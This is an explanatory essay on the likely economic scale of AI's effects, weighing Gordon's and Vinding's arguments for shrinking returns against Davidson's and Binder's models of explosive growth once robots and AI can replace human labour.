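# Practical limits to technological progress, past technology forecasts, and the likely scale of AI's effects

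## What the question is and what it depends on

Economists, engineers and forecasters have long disagreed about whether much more advanced technology would bring large or small practical gains. The dispute now centres on artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect machines to match or outdo people at most mental work, but it is unclear how much or how quickly that would change output, health or daily life. Much of the evidence on either side comes from earlier inventions and forecasts about them.

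The supersonic airliner Concorde, which Air France and British Airways flew from 1976 to 2003, was a technical gain that brought little practical gain, because few people would pay for the hours it saved. It crossed from New York to Paris in about three and a half hours, compared with eight on an ordinary jet, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Concorde Begins Service, Passengers Went Transatlantic in a Jiffy*. But it had only 100 seats, compared with nearly 400 on a Boeing 747, and a round trip cost about $12,000. Airlines ordered more than 100 Concordes, but the manufacturers built only 20, including prototypes and test vehicles. An air transport curator who flew on Air France's last Concorde flight recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Au Revoir, Concorde* (2004) that the planes often flew half full, with many passengers travelling as guests of the airline or on upgrades.

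Practical returns are the output, health, time or power that people gain from a technical improvement. Their size depends on three things that people tend to conflate when they argue about progress: how much better the technology becomes at its task, how much of life or the economy that task makes up, and how fast people and firms adopt the technology. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the other two. Rising AI test scores are evidence about improvement, while an office where everyone works as they did five years ago is evidence about adoption. People on opposite sides of the dispute often cite these two observations as if they contradicted each other.

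### A worked example

Take an invented economy and a new machine that speeds up paperwork. The share of all working hours that the machine frees is:

time saved on paperwork × paperwork's share of all work × share of paperwork for which people use the machine

Suppose the machine halves the time that paperwork takes, paperwork fills 40% of working hours, and people use the machine for 80% of it. This saves 16% of working hours (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). If people spend those hours on equally productive work, output rises by about 19% (1 ÷ 0.84). The table shows the results under different assumptions.

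| Case | Time saved on the task | Task's share of work | Adoption | Hours freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three high | 50% | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| Small improvement | 5% | 40% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Narrow task | 50% | 4% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Few users | 50% | 40% | 8% | 1.6% |
| Narrow task, instant machine | 100% | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |

If the value in any one column is a tenth as large, so is the result. The last row matters most for arguments about AI, because it shows how little even an impressive machine can do in a small part of the economy. A machine that works ten times as fast as a person saves 90% of the time on a task, and one that works a thousand times as fast saves 99.9%, so past a certain point further increases in speed hardly change the total.

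A weakness of this arithmetic is that it treats the three quantities as fixed and independent. A big enough improvement lowers the machine's price, so more people buy it, and may let the machine do new kinds of work, so the task's share grows. The formula also leaves out products that nobody could previously make at any price. Optimists about AI rely heavily on these omissions. They mostly claim that AI will come to do most kinds of work, rather than that it will do paperwork a thousand times faster.

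Economists who estimate AI's effect on output nonetheless use much the same multiplication. They usually measure total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery raises its total factor productivity when it gets more loaves from the same bakers and ovens. If it bakes more because it bought a second oven, it may only have raised its output per baker. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), combined existing estimates of AI's gains on particular tasks with evidence on how much of each industry's activity AI could affect and on likely adoption rates. It then added up the effects using a model of how industries buy from one another. Its main estimates were that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years.

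Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the method to other rich countries. They projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work) in the countries most exposed to it. Their three scenarios assume slow, medium and fast adoption, according to SUERF's policy brief of the same title. Both sets of estimates are necessarily based on task-level gains from AI systems older than those of late 2026, so the figures for those gains are more out of date than the method.

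### How the three quantities behave

Performance and adoption both tend to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a ceiling. The share of households that own a refrigerator has to follow this pattern because it cannot pass 100%. Physics sets the final ceiling on a technology's performance, and the distance left to that ceiling is the technology's headroom. Forecasters must usually guess the ceiling while the curve is still climbing. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to many trends, expected internet use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising, though they add that Modis had called his own figure notional.

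How much of the economy an improvement affects depends on the kind of technology. Concorde served a few long routes. Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which most industries came to use and which led to further inventions. Electricity, for example, led to the washing machine and the radio. Economists often put AI in the same group.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention, can be very slow even when the technology is very good. Electricity and computers took decades to transform business, as Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* noted in 2025 when it asked whether AI would do the same. According to VoxEU's *Should AI stay or should AI go*, AI's long-run effect on productivity depends on both how widely firms use it and how well they build it into their work, and a firm can use AI without building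 it in well.

A forecaster can reason from the details of the case (the inside view) or from how similar past cases turned out (the outside view). A family planning a new kitchen can add up the builder's time estimates for each step, or ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. For AI, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity will expect large gains after a long wait, while one who compares it with Concorde will expect an impressive technology that changes little.

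### Three views

The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI capability has risen fast. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Measured economic change has been modest by comparison. American output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) (the 3.6% is a single quarter's growth at an annual rate).

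One view is that each further advance takes more effort to find and benefits people less, so even very capable AI would add little to what they already have. A second is that very large gains are still possible, because technology is far from its physical limits and machines that could do most work, including research, would multiply output. A third is that the gains will be real but slow, because firms, laws and habits take decades to adapt to a new technology.

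These views disagree about different factors in the multiplication. People who expect shrinking returns doubt that the improvement will be large, or that it will reach much of what people care about. People who expect slow spread can accept both and still expect little for years, because they doubt that adoption will be fast. The two groups may therefore agree about the next ten years and disagree completely about the next fifty. AI's small effect so far is consistent with both positions. It is also consistent with the second view, if the large gains begin only once machines can do nearly all of the work.

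Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion collects both kinds of sceptical explanation for why daily life looks so unchanged. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions, which is the slow-spread answer. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound and that improvements near it are marginal. Smith thinks Chollet may be right but still expects large gains. His first reason is that firms can build more machine intelligence by investing in data centres, whereas nobody knows how to increase the number of human minds in the same way. On that argument, output could grow a great deal even if no machine is much cleverer than a clever person.

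### Why informed people disagree

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, ask why informed people disagree about whether AI's effects will be large, leaving aside whether those effects will be good or bad. They conclude that the disagreement depends mostly on beliefs about the history of technological change, and much less on knowledge of the technology itself.

Fisher and Severini sort the participants into two camps. "Transformationalists" expect continued AI development to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, and expect AGI to remake society. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the outcome is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Weak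 skeptics, such as Modis, are willing to make long-range forecasts but predict a different curve. Strong skeptics think that long-range forecasts of technology are worthless or a distraction. Fisher and Severini place the economist Daron Acemoglu close to the strong skeptics because he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Their best evidence is the long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis, because Modis's early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology levels off, but argues that a successor then takes over on a steeper S-curve, so overall progress stays exponential. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis replies that the whole sequence is itself one large S-curve and that humanity is somewhere near its middle.

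The mathematics explains why more data of the same kind would not have settled this early on. The standard S-curve is the logistic function

$$N(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed of growth and $t_0$ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost identical to the exponential $L e^{k(t - t_0)}$. At 5% of the ceiling the S-curve lies only 5% below the exponential, a difference that noisy historical data would easily hide. What someone sees in the data then depends on what they already believe about ceilings.

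According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a position on AI's long-run impact has to answer three questions, at least tacitly, and none of the answers can be scientifically proven. The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether people could recognise it. The second is how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The third is whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, which are necessary inputs or steps that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and becomes the runaway progress that Kurzweil calls the Singularity if innovations grow faster. Because the paper offers no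 unit for counting bottlenecks, these three outcomes are labels for expectations more than a model.

Fisher and Severini think this leaves transformationalists with the heavier burden of argument, because they need favourable answers to all three questions, and the strong transformationalists also need certainty. This seems right about Kurzweil but too harsh on more modest claims. The question about genuine intelligence hardly matters for output, because a machine that does the work raises output either way. Smith's case for large gains does not need endless exponential progress. A skeptic who says that AI will have changed little by 2076 is also making a fifty-year forecast.

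The paper is also a reading of prominent texts, not a survey, so it cannot measure how much of the disagreement among researchers comes from these beliefs. Fisher and Severini distrust the surveys that do exist. They suspect that respondents to the expert polls Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already absorbed ideas like Kurzweil's. They note that only 31% of those invited to one poll replied and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. These figures are a fair reason to doubt that the sample was representative, but they do not show where the respondents got their opinions.

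Their claim that the answers cannot be proved holds for the far future and for civilisation as a whole. It is weaker for the narrower claims that the dispute also depends on, because some of these can be tested. For example, Modis forecast a ceiling for internet use, and within twenty years American use was well above it.

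## The case that technology's practical returns are shrinking

People who hold this view accept that technology keeps improving, but they think the inventions that changed daily life most have already been made. The economist Robert Gordon made the best-known historical case for it in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012).

### Gains that could happen only once

Gordon starts with American life in 1870, when all but the rich lived in dark, smoky homes and housewives carried in all their water and carried out the waste. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Horse manure covered city streets, and life expectancy was 45. Within about thirty years inventors produced electric light, a workable car engine and the telephone, and cities built waterworks. By 1970 these inventions and their offshoots, such as air conditioning and the interstate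 highways, had transformed the country. Running water and water treatment largely ended water-borne disease, and antibiotics followed. Life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second.

Gordon argues that many of these gains could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to 550 miles an hour with the Boeing 707 in 1958, and airliners now fly a little slower to save fuel. Concorde was faster, but it no longer flies. Homes that froze in winter and baked in summer now stay at about 22°C all year, so better heating can add little. The population went from 75% rural to 80% urban. By about 1970 the country had made most of these gains, and growth in output per hour fell.

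| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | Electricity, engines, plumbing and their offshoots |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | Those gains run out, and computers add little |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | The internet and online commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | The internet's effect fades |

The internet revival lasted eight years, compared with 81 for the earlier inventions. Gordon calculates that an hour of work in 2012 would have produced $49.60 of output if the 1972–96 trend had continued, and $83.20 on the faster trend of 1948–72. It actually produced $53.90, so computers and the internet closed only about an eighth of the gap between the two trends.

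He also asks audiences to choose between two options. They can keep running water and indoor toilets but use no invention made since 2002, or they can have Facebook and the iPad but must walk to an outhouse at 3am in the rain. Nearly everyone chooses the first option. The exercise is useful for tempering excitement about gadgets, but it compares one decade of inventions with plumbing that American cities took forty years to install.

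The fact that the great gains cannot be repeated also doesn't show that growth will stay slow, because every invention happens only once. Growth will stay slow only if no unmet needs of similar size remain. That is plausible for warmth, light and clean water, because people can have enough of them, but much less plausible for illness, ageing or work. Gordon counts the near-elimination of heavy manual labour among the gains that cannot recur, but a machine that did most mental labour would be a new and different gain.

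Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, considered this possibility and described the effect of robots and AI as evolutionary, because they were replacing workers slowly and only in a minority of industries. That was a fair description in 2018, but it is weak evidence about later chatbots that can write a usable report or computer program. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), the think tank ITIF still expects modest effects over the next decade, although it hopes AI will lift productivity growth from its present low rate.

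The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. He compares the sources of past growth to low-hanging fruit. The United States had free land to settle, bright children who had never been to school, and a stock of major inventions to exploit, and by the 1970s it had used up most of each. Cowen is less pessimistic than Gordon about the future. He writes in his subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better", and new science could in principle supply new sources of growth.

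### What output statistics leave out

One reply to Gordon is that the gains continued but the statistics did not capture them. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) point out in *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* that an ordinary smartphone gives its owner more information and services than a billionaire could get in the 1990s. Much of this is free, so it adds little to measured output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also warn that national statistics could leave out much of the benefit of new technologies.

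Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, answers that the statistics have always missed a great deal, such as the benefit of clearing horses and their manure from the streets. Uncounted benefits could explain a slowdown only if they were larger now than they were in the past.

Uncounted benefits would have to be very large to explain the productivity slowdown. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock calculate that American output at the end of 2019 would have been $4.2 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. That is nearly $13,000 a year for each American. For most people, free maps, search and video probably aren't worth $13,000 a year more than the uncounted benefits of earlier decades. Mismeasurement may explain part of the slowdown, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

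### Gordon's forecast against the record

Gordon's 2014 paper forecast that output per hour in the whole American economy would grow by 1.3% a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007. He expected output per person to grow by only 0.9% a year, because an ageing population works fewer hours per head. He assumed that innovation would continue at its pace since 1972 rather than slow further, and he expected stagnating education to hold productivity back as well.

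So far growth has been faster than Gordon forecast, mostly because of recent years. According to official figures in The Tribune, output per hour grew by 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The average over the whole period is about 1.75%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gordon, because these figures cover only private business outside farming, while his forecast includes government, where statisticians mostly value output at what it costs and so record little productivity growth. But this difference in coverage cannot explain why growth sped up within the same series.

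Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that Gordon also has a $400 bet on the question with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who is more optimistic. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages over 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to the terms quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.2% for nearly seven years, so Gordon needs it to average less than about 1% a year for the rest of the decade, which is slower than in the sluggish years before 2020. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson only a 66% chance of winning in August 2026, but just 14 people had made a forecast.

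Revisions to the data could still change this assessment. Marketplace reported 2024 growth of 2.7%, but *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Parkiet on the latest American release, gives a revised figure of 3.2%.

Losing the bet would weaken Gordon's forecast more than his account of past growth. Growth of 2.2% is close to the 1891–1972 rate, but growth during the internet revival was even faster and faded after eight years. It is also unclear whether AI caused the recent improvement, since the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Mutikani reports in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that economists and policymakers are hoping for large productivity gains from AI spending.

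### More research for the same progress

Gordon's history cannot show why big inventions should have become rarer. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, offer a reason, which is that each step forward now takes far more research than it used to. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

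Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The economists estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that it reflects equipment and other costs as well as people.

Computer chips are the clearest case presented by Bloom and colleagues. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 41% a year. Bloom and colleagues find that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen by about 94%, although chip buyers saw the same steady progress throughout.

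The eighteenfold rise built up over roughly 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the industry had then stopped adding researchers and the difficulty had kept rising at the same rate, the next doubling would have taken about two years and three months, and the tenth about seven years. Progress would have slowed a great deal without stopping, at least until chips came near their physical limits.

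For crops, the economists compare growth in yields per acre with spending on research to raise them. For medicine, they compare new drugs, and the years of life saved from diseases such as cancer, with measures of research effort such as spending, publications and clinical trials. In both fields, research effort has generally risen much faster than results. They estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

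A study of single products could easily exaggerate the problem. Researchers who exhaust one line of work move to another, so productivity can fall in every old field while new fields make up the difference. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock therefore say only that ideas seem harder to find "at least in some areas". Bloom and colleagues partly meet this objection by also studying whole firms and the whole economy, where new products count.

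Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions whether constant percentage growth should be the standard for judging if ideas are getting harder to find. A doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling did in the early 1970s, so the average researcher now adds far more transistors than before. For practical returns, however, percentages are probably the better measure, because an extra $1,000 a year matters much more to a poor household than to a rich one. If each doubling of income improves life by about the same amount, then research that achieves a smaller percentage gain also improves people's lives less.

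Growth can stay steady while research productivity falls, provided research effort rises to match, as it did with chips. Economists worry that the effort may stop rising, because the number of researchers cannot outgrow the population for ever. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, has since argued that most American growth since the 1950s came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely. He attributes only about a fifth to population growth, the one source in his model that could last.

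AI could change this, because software that did research would add to the effective number of researchers without population growth. By the economists' estimate for the whole economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, and the supply of computing power has grown much faster. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the research AI can do. A system that proposes a thousand new drugs adds little if each still needs a clinical trial that takes years. The finding is therefore a strong reason to expect slower growth if people continue to do most research, but a much weaker one if AI takes over most of it.

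### Vinding's case against a growth explosion

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), applies these arguments to the claim that AI will make the economy grow many times faster. He points out that most economists expect growth to decline, and cites Gordon, Cowen, and Bloom and colleagues on the slowdown in innovation. He adds that Moore's Law is ending, that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have fallen behind their earlier trend, and that machines such as electric motors are already too efficient to improve much.

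Several of Vinding's premises about computing have not held up. He acknowledged that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown exponentially from 2012 to 2018, but he thought that the growth had then stopped and that much of it was unsustainable, noting that the AI company DeepMind had lost $572 million in 2018. Training runs kept growing. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly a hundred times as much computing as training the largest systems of 2018, and companies have since spent far more than DeepMind lost. The supercomputer ranking has also become a poor guide, because it leaves out many of the private data centres where companies train AI.

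These errors weaken his case that AI itself would soon slow down. They matter much less to his argument that fast progress in computing need not produce fast growth in the rest of the economy.

In an earlier essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), Vinding suggests that economic growth may already have peaked. World output grew by almost 6% in 1965 but only about 3.5% in 2012, though the economy had doubled three times in between. He argues that three doublings had always brought faster growth before. If the decline in growth rates after 1965 mirrors the earlier rise, growth will fall to 1.8% around 2037 and 1% around 2082.

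The slowdown is real, but Vinding gives no mechanism that would make the fall mirror the rise, and he presents the pattern only as a hypothetical model. The model also implies growth of about 2.5% in 2012, a percentage point below the figure in his table, although he notes that other sources give about 2.5%. Part of the slowdown comes from world population growth, which has roughly halved since the late 1960s, so the economy has been gaining workers and researchers more slowly. AI systems that could do their work would reverse that.

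Vinding's deeper disagreement with people who expect an explosion is about what drives growth. In one model he describes, individual intelligence is by far the main limit on progress, so once machines surpass people in enough mental abilities, the economy could double in months or weeks. In the other, which he favours, progress comes from an economy of tools, including laboratory instruments, factories, mines and power stations, and human thinking is an important part but only one of many. A million extra programmers would soon need more chips and electricity than were available.

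Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and better chips give it better computers for designing the next ones. The company has improved its own tools this way for decades, with large teams of people and machines that together can do what no individual could, but its growth slowed as it became larger. On this model, AI that helps to build better AI continues a familiar process. Vinding puts the chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in less than a year at under 20%. Such a doubling is much more extreme than explosive growth as the researcher Tom Davidson defined it in 2021, which is growth of world output above 30% a year. Someone could therefore share Vinding's doubts and still expect growth far beyond anything on record.

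Intel is an imperfect comparison because people still made many of the decisions at every stage. Faster computers could not speed up the engineers' thinking, and the company could not copy its best engineers. Vinding's point that computers have far surpassed people at arithmetic since about 1950 without causing an explosion has the same problem. Computers took over one kind of mental work and people still did the rest, so human speed limited the whole process. Vinding asks why surpassing people at planning or programming should have a greater effect. A plausible answer is that planning and programming include much of the work that people still had to do.

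Vinding's evidence from prehistory has a similar weakness. Human brains have not grown in the past 20,000 years, while tools and output have grown enormously, and he concludes that tools and culture made the difference. But the population also grew several thousandfold, so far more people could invent and share ideas. Because the number of minds and the stock of tools grew together, it is hard to tell from the historical record how much growth would follow if minds increased much faster than tools.

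## The case that advanced AI would raise output many times over

The strongest case for very large gains from AI is that factories could produce workers as well as machinery. Today, a firm that doubles its sales can order twice as many machines, but nobody can manufacture more people. If software could do any mental job and robots any physical one, each year's output could pay for a larger workforce the next year. The argument doesn't depend on new physics, and its most cautious version assumes no inventions beyond the AI and the robots.

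### Why growth speeds up when output can buy labour

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set out the economics for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. A common growth model shows the main idea:

$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops, which helps until nobody is left to use them. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, because a second set of identical factories and workers can use the same designs to produce the same amount again. If technology also doubles, output quadruples.

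Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is always accumulable, because people can invest part of what they produce. He argues that labour was also accumulable until about 1880, because more output fed more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over the centuries. Then families in industrial countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. Robots that could do human work would make labour accumulable again.

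The historical evidence for this is uncertain. As support, Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a single change around the Industrial Revolution.

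The argument about robots also follows from models built to explain modern growth, so it doesn't depend entirely on that history. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) distinguish between AI that automates production and AI that automates research. If AI automates only production, labour grows along with capital, and output becomes proportional to the stock of machines and robots. If every $100 of that stock yields $40 of output a year and its owners reinvest half of that output, the stock grows by 20% a year (ignoring wear). That is far faster than any rich economy has grown for long, but the growth rate stays constant.

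If AI also automates research, a larger stock includes more automated researchers, so technology improves and growth speeds up. Once technology has doubled, the same $100 yields $80 a year and the stock grows by 40%.

In this simple model, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, because the number of AI researchers keeps multiplying. Davidson reaches the same conclusion in more detailed models with realistic values. The result is less certain if output also depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land. Better technology then has to make up for the shortage, and whether it can depends on how quickly research gets harder. The same is true if AI automates research but people still do the production.

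Growth takes off in these models only if AI is also a very good substitute for people. In many of them, some quantity of machines, perhaps a very large one, must be able to replace any worker completely. Automating a fixed list of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Davidson concludes that explosive growth would require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use. The economist Robin Hanson found a similar pattern in a 2001 model, in which machines first take the jobs they are best suited to and eventually take most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%.

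Davidson thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that robots able to replace human workers would cause explosive growth. That estimate assumes such robots exist, so his probability of explosive growth this century is lower. He also finds stagnation highly plausible if such AI does not arrive, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. Gordon largely agrees with him about this. In a survey Davidson cites, economists expected output per person to grow by about 2.1% a year to 2100, but they were not asked to consider advanced AI.

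Growth of 30% a year has no precedent, but Davidson replies that growth of 3% a year had none before about 1900 either. A more serious weakness is that, by his own account, he spent very little time on possible bottlenecks, such as slow experiments and scarce materials. His judgement that they would probably not prevent 30% growth is mostly intuition.

### How fast machines could copy themselves

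Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, tries to replace some of that intuition with industrial data in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

Suppose a workshop has 100 machines, each of which can build one copy of itself in a year. After a year there are 200, and after ten years more than 100,000. If a tenth of the original machines wear out in the first year, the workshop ends that year with 190. Now suppose that every machine needs an operator and there are only 100 operators. Extra machines would stand idle, so the workshop builds only enough to replace those that wear out. A rich economy is in roughly this position today. But if the workshop can also build a robot operator with a tenth of the work needed to build a machine, it can make about 91 machines with operators in the first year and, after losing the ten that wear out, end with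 181.

No real machine copies itself. Steel mills need ore and electricity, machine makers need steel, and power stations need machinery. But all of a country's industries together can make nearly everything that those industries use. Governments publish input-output tables that record what each industry buys from every other, and Binder combines the American tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then looks for the fastest rate at which the whole set could grow, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised. In simplified notation, he solves

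$$x = Mx + Wx + gCx$$

where $x$ lists the output of every industry. The right-hand side shows where that output goes. $Mx$ is the materials that industries use up, $Wx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $gCx$ is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate $g$. Nothing is left for consumers. Binder finds the mix of industries that gives the highest possible $g$, then adds real-world costs one at a time. The table converts his rates into doubling times.

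| Assumption added at each step | Doubling time with plants used as now | Doubling time with plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Industry must build the robots and computers that replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment sits unused for one month and new buildings for six | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
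| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The last row matters most because people would certainly consume something. In that row, the economy grows about 26% a year if plants are used as they are now, slightly below Davidson's 30% threshold, and about 38% if they run day and night. Either would be roughly ten times the world economy's current growth rate.

Binder expects robots and computers to be cheap compared with wages, so they add little to the doubling time. A humanoid robot has much the same parts as a car, and he assumes it would cost $30,000 in mass production. If it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in about six weeks. The cost of computing is less certain because it depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

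Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter account for general readers, that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. In his own series, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants are used as much as they are now. This is a large effect, though growth would still be extremely fast.

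There is some evidence that input-output tables can predict what industry will need. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was looking only five years ahead, to an economy with much the same industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%, so Binder has to assume that methods recorded at one scale still work at a much larger one.

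Changing the mix of industries would also take time. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long the present American economy would take to double its energy output, which he uses as a stand-in for overall size. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The first is slower because the country makes too few machine tools for such growth and because power stations need so much equipment. The model also assumes that a planner directs investment towards the fastest growth from the first day, which real investors would not do.

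In other respects, Binder's assumptions are cautious. He assumes no new technology and keeps production methods designed around human workers. An automated factory could do without offices, canteens and payroll systems. It could also use older methods that needed more workers but less machinery, since robot labour would be cheap. A steel mill in 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but used less equipment for each ton of steel. With changes like these, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

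Energy could slow this growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that with present technology, and without the equipment that serves only human workers, the economy could grow at a maximum rate of 1.15 a year, doubling about every seven months. If the economy ran on today's solar panels instead of fossil fuels, the maximum would fall to 0.48 a year, a doubling about every 17 months.

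### Objections to the calculation

In the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) asked Binder about these figures. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is.

The objection is correct. Binder calculates a maximum growth rate, and an economy can easily grow more slowly than that. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and concedes that they may be right. But even with full automation, growth would be slow if owners chose not to reinvest or governments did not let them.

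Full automation also requires robots that can match the dexterity of human hands, and present robots often can't. Binder replies that robots have mainly lacked intelligent control. Amputees farm and weld with simple split-hook prostheses, which are cruder than today's robot hands, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples show that simple hardware can do skilled work under good control, but not that it can do so as quickly or cheaply as a person. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where nobody could be present. If robots worked at a third of the assumed speed, industry would need three times as many, which is well within the tenfold cost increase that Binder tests. It would matter more if robots could not do some essential jobs at all, because people would have to keep doing them.

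Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This usefully corrects the idea that a single unautomated task would stop growth immediately. But it assumes that freed workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if the task is surgery or repairing chip-making machines. It also assumes that labour is what runs short, but more workers would not speed up a slow chemical process or a safety test. Binder acknowledges that robots and chips depend on much longer supply chains than energy does, and that these could be a tighter limit.

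Regulation could stop an industrial boom that is technically possible. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the boom but thinks competition would make a complete stop very hard to maintain. If one American state banned robot factories, builders would go to another, and a country that refused them would soon have a much smaller industrial base than one that allowed them. This is a persuasive argument that a permanent worldwide ban is unlikely, but many countries could still restrict the technology for years before they saw a rival pull ahead. Binder regards a few years' delay as minor because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but someone asking what AI will change in the next decade would reasonably disagree.

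Consumer demand may also limit growth, because people may eventually not want much more. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At the rate he gives for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is one doubling every 20 months, a tenfold increase would take about five and a half years. Ordinary consumer demand could therefore support several years of very fast growth, but probably not several decades. Binder expects firms and countries to keep reinvesting beyond that point to stay ahead of one another. An arms race, for example, could use a great deal of steel but would add little to people's health or comfort.

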